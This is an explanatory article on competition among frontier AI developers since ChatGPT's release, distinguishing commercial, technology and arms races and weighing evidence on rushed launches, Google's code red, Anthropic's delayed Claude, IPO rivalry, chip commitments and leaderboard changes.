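# Competition among frontier AI developers since ChatGPT, and the "arms race" argument in AI policy

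## The companies, and three kinds of race

Frontier AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models with capabilities at or near the current best. Competition among them intensified after 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and it now involves a handful of large American firms and several Chinese ones. Executives, journalists and politicians usually call it a race, and often an arms race. They use these terms for at least three situations: firms competing for customers, firms trying to be first to a technology whose first owner takes most of the reward, and states building up military power against each other. Much of the policy debate depends on which of these a speaker means.

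### Models, chips and money

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters, which it uses to guess the next word or fragment of a word in a passage. The parameters start with arbitrary values. During training, a computer takes passages from a huge collection of text, compares the model's guesses with the words that really follow, and adjusts the parameters to make such guesses slightly better. It repeats this across trillions of words. Predicting text well requires much of what people would call knowledge, since the next word may be the answer to a sum or the name of a protein. Further training, on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and writes software.

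Better models have needed more chips because the computing required for training grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a developer that doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text needs four times the computing. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One advanced chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand would need about two and a half weeks. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes still more chips.

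Developers have paid for this because the resulting improvements have been fairly regular. "Scaling laws" are the measured relationships between a model's performance and the parameters, text and computing used to train it. One of the founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, recalled a conviction within OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing and that "there's almost no end to this", as quoted by Contrary Research. That conviction relied on a pattern in past data, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the pattern will hold.

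Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the figure at roughly $800 billion after reading the company's stock-market prospectus (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The spending is spread over many years. Under one set of contracts, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for chips once its supplier has delivered them all, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's entire revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026.

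Several of the companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some definitions require a system to be able to do most paid jobs, while others require it to pick up an unfamiliar task as readily as a person does, so a system might meet one definition years before the other. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

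### The companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk. It has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft owns a little under a quarter of it, has supplied much of its computing power and sells products built on its models.

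Google's researchers did much of the work that language models are based on. The company bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Google can pay for AI with money from its advertising business, an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

Anthropic, a serious competitor to OpenAI, was founded by former OpenAI employees who worried about how OpenAI was building AI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, and several colleagues left in December 2020 after disagreeing with the leadership about this, and launched the new company four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. They shared the belief in scaling, but thought it also required alignment, the work of getting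 a system to act on the values its makers intend, which extra computing does not supply. Anthropic had $124 million in funding when it was announced in 2021. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) contrasted its description of itself, "safety and research", with OpenAI's "research and deployment". Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model.

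Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became prominent in AI through Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after he had left OpenAI's board. The company, which makes the Grok chatbot, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its open-weight model R1, released in January 2025, drew worldwide attention because it performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models of the time.

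These firms are also one another's suppliers and shareholders. Google and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic in a private sale in November 2026, The Korea Times reported. Anthropic will pay its supplier SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month.

### Rivalry for customers

In its most ordinary sense, "AI race" means commercial rivalry. Companies compete for revenue, chiefly from subscriptions and from businesses that build on their models, and for the investment that revenue attracts. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) used "race" in this sense, in quotation marks, when it placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX. It credited the lead to Anthropic's early focus on business customers but said the lead could be fleeting because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own build-out.

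Nothing in this contest resembles a finish line. A customer who prefers a rival's model next spring can move, and several firms can prosper at once, as several carmakers do. Nor does being early settle much. Anthropic started five years after OpenAI, and in May 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to The New Indian Express. In November it sold a record $81.3 billion of shares to the public, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. (Press accounts called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one sets aside Google, Meta and SpaceX, for which AI is one business among several.)

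These large numbers don't necessarily mean that the firms are burning money in desperation to stay in the contest. Hindustan Times reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but on Mowshowitz's reading, nearly all of that is an accounting loss because the company had to revalue notes held by investors when its own value rose, and its cash flow for the period was positive by $3.9 billion.

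Rivalry of this kind often benefits everyone except the rivals. In a price war, each firm would prefer that all of them kept prices up, but each has a reason to undercut the others, and consumers gain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives this example alongside pollution, where firms are also stuck in behaviour that none of them would choose for the group, but the public is harmed. All three authors, who gave OpenAI as their affiliation, were concerned that competition over AI might turn out more like pollution.

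### A technology race

A technology race is narrower. Askell and colleagues define it as a competition to develop a technology in which the first company to succeed gets the biggest reward. The reward shrinks with each later place, so speed has value beyond that of having the product. Patent races are the standard example. In AI, the competitors are the frontier developers, and the prize people most often name is AGI or superintelligence, with whatever wealth and power it would bring the first company to have it.

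Whether AI companies are in such a race depends on how much being first is worth. A first mover can keep its methods secret, lock in users who find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. A late mover can copy what worked, watch how the market and regulators behave, and avoid the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a literature which holds that late movers often do better, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, those with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, rather than as a prediction. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI is some evidence against a strong first-mover advantage in selling chatbots and coding tools. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, which would be a different product with different rewards.

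It is just as uncertain whether the race has a finish line. Much writing on AI races assumes that the race ends when somebody builds AGI, but Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative. They describe an alternative, the perpetual research race, in which firms compete to stay ahead with no fixed endpoint. Such a race still rewards speed, especially when the gap between the firms is small. A leader with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

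A perpetual race could become one with an end if being ahead helped a company pull further ahead. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, so the company with the best model also improves fastest. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan in its prospectus and claims that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. A prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, but the claim is a clear example of technology-race reasoning. David Hsu of the Wharton School read the filing similarly. He told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. CBS News also reported that AI does not yet improve itself in this sense.

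The most extreme kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for good. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". In the board game Monopoly, similarly, a player with enough hotels can use the rents to buy more, and the others can delay losing but not prevent it. Askell and colleagues point out that a lead can be dangerous long before it is decisive, and ask the reader to imagine a company today whose cyberattack and cyberdefence tools are a decade ahead of everyone else's.

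In race dynamics, each developer moves faster than it would choose to because it expects its rivals to do the same. In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a standard, such as safety testing, because they would fall behind if they kept it. For example, two haulage firms might both promise overnight delivery. One lets its drivers skip their rest breaks and starts to win contracts, so the other does the same to keep its customers. They end up with about the same share of the work as before, but their drivers are more tired. In a race to the top, competition raises the standard. If one firm advertises its rested drivers and customers begin to insist on them, the other firm has to improve too.

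### An arms race between states

An arms race is a reciprocal build-up of military power by rival states, each reacting to the other. The prize is power relative to the rival, so a gain for one side is a loss for the other. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from the late 1890s until war broke out in 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union later did the same with nuclear weapons. An arms race has no finish line. Arms races have stopped when the parties signed a treaty, when one of them gave up or collapsed, or when they fought. Scholars disagree about whether the build-up itself makes war more likely. People also apply the phrase to non-military contests, such as the one between spammers and spam filters, and some critics object to applying it to AI at all.

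Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. In this situation, called the security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. For example, a householder might buy a guard dog after a burglary down the street. The family next door, whose children play by the fence, see a dangerous animal and buy one of their own. Each household is now better protected against burglars but has a dangerous dog next door. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when defensive weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

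### Two questions

A race between companies is most easily confused with a race between states when people invoke the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. If the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, no government could treat the contest between OpenAI and Google as ordinary business, and a company's lead would be a national lead. That conclusion assumes both that such an advantage is possible and that a government could use what a company in its territory had built.

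Recent American experience gives some reason to doubt that the second holds automatically. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and his defense secretary told officials to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that, as The New Indian Express noted, normally applies to foreign adversaries. The dispute shows that a leading American developer and the American military are separate actors with separate aims, though it does not show that Washington is outside an arms race.

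Different kinds of race call for different evidence. If OpenAI brings a release forward because Anthropic, a company in the same city, is about to publish a model, that is evidence about how companies behave and hardly at all about China. If Beijing raises military spending on AI in response to an American programme, that is evidence about how states behave, and it would be even if every company involved were a monopoly. DeepSeek is harder to classify, because a strong model from a Chinese firm is both a competitor's product and, to many in Washington, a sign of a rival state's progress. There are therefore two questions to keep apart. The first is whether the companies are racing one another, each moving faster than it would choose to because of the others. The second is whether the United States and China are in an arms race, each building up AI as military power in reaction to the other.

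## How ChatGPT's release changed rivals' plans

Whether the companies are racing one another depends on what each would have done on its own. There is an unusual amount of evidence about this for the months around ChatGPT's release, because journalists have since learned some of what OpenAI and its rivals were planning beforehand. The commercial contest among the big technology companies had begun before the launch, although the usual account of it, which Prakash (2023) gave in Fortune, is that the launch "kicked off" an arms race. OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT when it did partly because of a rumour about a competitor.

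### OpenAI's two weeks

In 2022, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Company officials at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah, attributes this to four unnamed people. By the same account, Sam Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told staff to get one ready as fast as they could. One of them remembered the instruction as "We got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

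The journalist Karen Hao had already reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried out a chatbot after hearing about Anthropic's, first with Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic in November 2023 and later in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She also relied largely on unnamed employees, so her account and this one may share sources and are not fully independent.

OpenAI's executives told a different story soon after the launch. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the project began in early 2022 as a way to improve the company's language models, since people in conversation constantly reveal whether an answer was any good. Early testers didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted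 he had not been sure it would work. No rival appears in this account. Kahn did mention a cynical explanation, that OpenAI was raising money at the time and wanted something to show investors, but the company called the timing a coincidence.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Brockman explained why OpenAI had an unused chatbot, and Reuters' sources explained why OpenAI released it in November. Brockman spoke under his own name within two months of the event, which makes his account more credible, but company presidents rarely admit that a much smaller competitor frightened them. Reuters' sources were freer to say so, but they were recalling events three and a half years old, when both companies were preparing to sell shares and had reputations to protect.

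Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected much from ChatGPT. Altman said he would have predicted about a tenth of the excitement. OpenAI's business customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and the company presented the chatbot as a research preview. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Management may have been in a hurry, or may have thought the product too minor to bring to the board.

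The chatbot in the rumour was Claude. Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. So OpenAI was hurrying to beat a product that its rival had so far chosen not to release. But outsiders can't easily tell a model on hold from one about to launch, and expecting a rival to act is enough to create race dynamics.

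### Google's code red

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had let a small number of people try. 9to5Google (2022) reported that employees at a December 2022 staff meeting worried that the company was falling behind, and that one asked whether keeping LaMDA from the public had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur.

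Google's management was less relaxed than this suggests. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of senior executives, including Dean, met to review the company's AI products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red" and overturned existing plans so that AI work could move faster. (Altman declared one at OpenAI in December 2025.) Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several strategy meetings. A New York Times article, carried by Deccan Herald, relied on unnamed insiders for the founders' return and on an internal slide presentation for much of the rest. According to the slides, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

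The slides are the best evidence about any company in this period, since Google wrote them at the time and for its own use. Google made accuracy and safety priorities for the search demonstration. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. This difference between products doesn't establish that Google had held the same products to a higher standard before ChatGPT.

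Other sources give evidence of a change over time. Kahn, citing the Times, reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" its appetite for risk. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google employees and reviewed internal documents for *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which appeared in Insurance Journal. The employees said Google's leaders decided in December that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products for readiness, and they still had to reach 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, rather than 99.

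On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that selected testers would get it first and the public "in the coming weeks". The first public demonstration went badly, and Google's share price fell. At a staff meeting in early March, one employee called the effort "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", according to Fortune (2023). Pichai disagreed and said Google had long worked on AI.

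Other employees objected to the product itself. Bloomberg found that nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal note that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". People familiar with the matter said that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai said the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the team's list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders, who judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

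Some employees did not think this was reckless, and told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google also kept the chatbot out of its main search page, so it seems to have hurried most where a mistake would do it the least harm. Fortune (2023) complained that in April Pichai said little about search except that people would at some point be able to ask a language model questions there.

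### Microsoft, Meta and Musk

Microsoft had the most to gain from upsetting the search market. Its search engine, Bing, handled about 3% of searches worldwide, while Google handled more than 90%. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when, according to Kahn, its chief executive Satya Nadella was desperate to show that the company could compete in AI. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Nadella launched a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot and told reporters, "The race starts today." Microsoft's plan predated that statement. Its search engineers have written that OpenAI showed them the underlying model in the summer of 2022, and Bing already offered an image generator built on OpenAI's technology. Nadella also had a commercial reason to announce a race, since he was launching a product against a rival that dominated search.

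Meta released Galactica, a language model built to help scientists, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model wrote fluent scientific nonsense. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its next model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for it, and somebody leaked the parameters within about a week. This release was probably not a reaction to ChatGPT, since Meta had shared an earlier model, OPT, with researchers on similar terms in May 2022. Meta seems more likely to have been reacting to ChatGPT when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, created a product group for generative AI at the end of February, and when it released Llama 2, which most businesses could use commercially for free, on 18 July. This is an inference from the order of events, because Meta's internal plans from before ChatGPT have not become public in the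 same way as Google's.

Elon Musk may have been responding to ChatGPT when he founded an AI company. In April 2023, SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) noted that he was raising money for an AI startup and had also called for a pause in developing such systems. He announced xAI on 12 July. Musk had no product to release earlier than planned, so his case is evidence that ChatGPT's success attracted a new competitor, but not evidence about whether existing ones sped up.

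### How much earlier?

| Release | Already under way | Date | Brought forward by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chatbot work since early 2022; a March 2023 launch under consideration | 30 November 2022 | About three and a half months | Unnamed sources in Daily Sabah; named executives in Kahn on the earlier work |
| New Bing (Microsoft) | Partnership with OpenAI since 2019 | 7 February 2023 | Unknown | Public statements |
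| LLaMA (Meta) | OPT shared with researchers in May 2022 | 24 February 2023 | Probably little | Earlier release on similar terms |
| Claude (Anthropic) | First version trained in spring 2022, then held back | 14 March 2023 | Unknown | The company's own statement |
| Bard (Google) | LaMDA in limited testing | Announced 6 February, opened 21 March 2023 | Between nothing and many months | Internal slides, 18 mostly unnamed workers, Pichai |
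| xAI (Musk) | No product | Announced 12 July 2023 | Does not apply | Press reports |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | LLaMA | 18 July 2023 | Unknown | Order of events |

The figure for ChatGPT is the time between its release and GPT-4's on 14 March 2023. It is rough because OpenAI had only considered a March launch, and the assistant it had in mind for March would have been a different product using a stronger model.

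Pichai is the only person to have publicly estimated how much later Google would have launched a chatbot without ChatGPT. At a conference in October 2025, he said Google would probably have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line", as both NDTV and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported. If he was counting from November 2022, that is when Bard came out, so ChatGPT did not bring the launch forward. Pichai has an interest in saying so, because it makes Google look close behind rather than caught out. He also said that in late 2022 the chatbot still had many issues and would have been risky to release. Google's own employees were still finding serious issues in February and March 2023. Either Google fixed most of the others in four months or it became willing to launch with more issues than before. The reports of Gennai's meeting and of the overruled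 evaluation support the second explanation, which would mean that Google was racing by lowering its standard for release, even if it did not change the date.

ChatGPT's effect on Google's priorities is clearer than its effect on the timing of Google's plans. Business Insider (2024) reported that Pichai moved teams onto AI and put more resources into the work, and that the merger that formed Google DeepMind followed in 2023. Companies' enthusiasm for AI is much weaker evidence that their plans changed. Economists at the San Francisco Fed counted more than five times as many sentences about AI in companies' earnings calls after ChatGPT's release, then asked whether this was "cheap talk" or came with investment.

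Public demand also makes it harder to attribute all of this to race dynamics. More than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days, which showed every technology company that the public wanted chatbots. Even a company with no competitors would have sped up after learning that. Showing that rivals made a developer move faster than it wanted to requires evidence that it disliked the tradeoff, such as a lowered safety score or an overruled review. Some such evidence exists for Google. OpenAI's two-week order is an even clearer case of pressure from rivals, because Altman gave it before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be, but the sources for it are weaker.

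The rivalry began before ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, might monopolise AGI, and Musk has called it a "counterweight to Google", as Fortune reported. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm after Altman and others concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete with companies of that size. In an earlier episode much like Bard's, OpenAI at first restricted access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, for fear of misuse. One former employee told Kahn that the company reversed this as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI replied that careful testing had given it confidence in its safeguards. The evidence is only suggestive, since the source is unnamed and OpenAI disputes the account, but if the account is true, competitive pressure affected a safety decision at OpenAI before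 ChatGPT existed.

### Claude's delay as a signal

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back became well known through *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will lose something if it backs down. A company that gives up something valuable to be careful is more believable than one that only promises to be careful, because anyone can make that promise.

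Imbrie and colleagues distinguish four kinds of costly signal. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs at the start, for example by building test facilities. It can also take on installment costs, which fall due in the future, or reducible costs, which it pays up front but may earn back. They class the delay of Claude's release as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up revenue it might have earned. They write that by delaying, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quoted that sentence.

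Imbrie and colleagues judged OpenAI less favorably in the comparison. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4, reporting the model's tests and risks, and they thought this could have been a good signal. In their view, the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it, because competitors had reacted by speeding up or bypassing their own reviews. Google, for instance, had created a "green lane" to get products through faster.

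Toner was on OpenAI's board when she published the paper. A source told The New Yorker, according to The Decoder's summary of its report, that Altman confronted her over the paper and then tried to have her removed, and that other directors found he had misrepresented their views to one another. Altman conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

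The case for Claude's delay as a costly signal has two weaknesses. A signal needs a recipient, but Anthropic explained the delay only on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude. Until then, OpenAI had heard only the rumour. The size of the sacrifice is also hard to judge. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up the chance to own the industry's most popular product, but in 2022 the sacrifice would have looked modest. OpenAI's projected revenue for that year was just under $30 million, and its own executives had low hopes for a chatbot.

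The restraint was also conditional. Anthropic said it finally released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is consistent with a sincere wish not to speed others up, because withholding Claude after ChatGPT's release would have slowed nobody down. It also means the policy lasted only until a competitor released its own chatbot. Even so, the delay may have achieved something, since Google's code red might have come several months sooner if Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022 and it had become popular.

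Anthropic moved to the frontier in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Some people who had discussed release plans with the company's leaders felt misled, because they had understood that it would release only models weaker than the best available. In its public statement of March 2023, Anthropic had promised only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". According to Reuters' sources, Dario Amodei was redirecting researchers towards reasoning models by late 2024 because OpenAI had done well with them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it judged the model's skill at cyberattacks too dangerous for general release. When it had withheld a model in 2022, it had been concerned about the pace of the whole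 field.

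## How competition carried on: releases, money and staff

By late 2025 OpenAI had a lead to defend. Journalists have documented cases of AI companies reacting to each of four things their competitors did: releasing products, raising money, recruiting staff and succeeding in research. It is harder to show that these reactions sped up the whole field, because companies with similar methods and eager customers might have moved just as quickly without watching one another.

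### The second code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) based its account of the memo on a report by The Information, a technology news site. Altman put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. He also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, which had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

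The delay to advertising is the best evidence that OpenAI felt under pressure. The company was spending more cash than it took in and counting on raising another $100 billion, yet it put off a new source of income to respond to a competitor. ChatGPT still had far more users, with 800 million a week against Gemini's 650 million a month. A service's weekly count is normally lower than its monthly one, so the real gap was wider than the difference between these figures.

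It is less clear whether the code red brought GPT-5.2 forward. Ten days isn't long enough to train such a model, so OpenAI must have had it nearly ready, though it may have hurried the last stages. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 98 days after GPT-5, according to dates collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. The code red may not explain the shorter gap, because OpenAI also left 28 days between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, when it isn't known to have declared one.

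### Chips and shares

Developers reserve scarce chips years in advance, which keeps competitors from using them. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The total nearly doubles with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned, which explains much of the difference between published estimates. Hindustan Times reported that at least $110 billion will go to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029.

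Anthropic owes the $417 billion no matter how its business does, so skipping a release would be costly. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of the customers using those models would presumably have kept using an older Claude without a new one, but they would probably have paid less. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimated that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to TechCentral.ie.

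There is less direct evidence that one company's spending raises another's. Meta raised the lower end of its planned spending range for 2026, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion, and its shares fell, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). A company that spends more when its shareholders object may be afraid of falling behind, or it may expect more demand than they do. If every company increased its spending at once, they could also all be relying on the same forecasts.

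The stock-market filings of June 2026 are a better-documented case. In May many advisers still expected OpenAI to take the first steps towards going public. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator, and OpenAI confirmed its own submission on 8 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as potentially "leapfrogging" its rival. According to Daily Sabah, executives at both companies had pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks set up barriers between the teams working for each.

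Listing first had two possible advantages. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. The first company to list could also influence how investors read the other's accounts. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the share it passes on to Amazon and Google, whereas OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share first. OpenAI told its investors and employees that Anthropic's method overstated its revenue by billions of dollars.

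A week is too short to prepare a draft prospectus, so OpenAI must have started work before Anthropic's announcement. Daily Sabah's unnamed sources described a clash between Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could be ready so soon. But on 8 June OpenAI said that a listing "may be a while", in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO*. In September Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised", and by the time Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, OpenAI was aiming for 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO* (2026).

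Waiting seems to have done OpenAI fairly little harm. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* reported that OpenAI raised $11 billion privately in November at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion. According to AI Central, it had earlier wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, though the fall in technology shares that autumn may have contributed as much to the shortfall as Anthropic did. At least in this case, OpenAI was able to let its rival go ahead even though it had expected to go first.

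Shared ownership also softens the rivalry. Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic, so it recovers a little of what it loses when a business chooses Claude over Gemini.

### Researchers and ideas

Meta had fallen well behind by April 2025, when it released Llama 4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Llama 4 was about ten points below o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Meta set up a group called Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. It also recruited researchers from its rivals, offering some of them millions of dollars. In June 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was adjusting pay. Goldman reported that by December dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief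 Mira Murati. Goldman did not say how many went to each.

Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was only about three points behind the leading model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a separate index, ranked Meta third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The recruits probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

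Recruitment like this doesn't necessarily speed up the field. Meta gains a researcher whom OpenAI loses, and both may lose some months while the new hire settles in and former colleagues take over the work. In the longer term, researchers bring the methods they know to their new employers, which keeps any one company's lead short.

Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and developers train it on large numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Anthropic turned to the same approach after seeing it succeed, and released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. A company that knows a method works can stop spending money on the alternatives, even if it doesn't know the details.

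Google and DeepSeek had released their own reasoning models in January, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. They could hardly have built them from nothing in that time, so some of the work had probably begun earlier. After Anthropic released a successful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI moved resources into its own equivalent, Codex. In both cases a competitor's success changed what a company worked on, but that doesn't establish that the company worked any faster than before.

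### Seventeen changes of leader

Epoch's index makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. It uses results from more than 50 of them. The underlying method gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and assumes that the model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half marks. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The index has the weaknesses of the tests it uses. For example, developers can train for particular tests, and Epoch acknowledges that this makes some models look more capable than they are.

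GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, and none has lasted 100 days.

This record is weaker evidence of a race than it appears. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a typical new leader is only about two points ahead of the previous one. Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score is larger than that; it estimates GPT-5.5 Pro's score at 161, with a range from 158 to 170. In June 2026 Epoch announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported, but a later version of the table has GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. Similarly, GPT-5.2, the model that followed the code red, scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro in an early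 version of the index and slightly above it in a later one.

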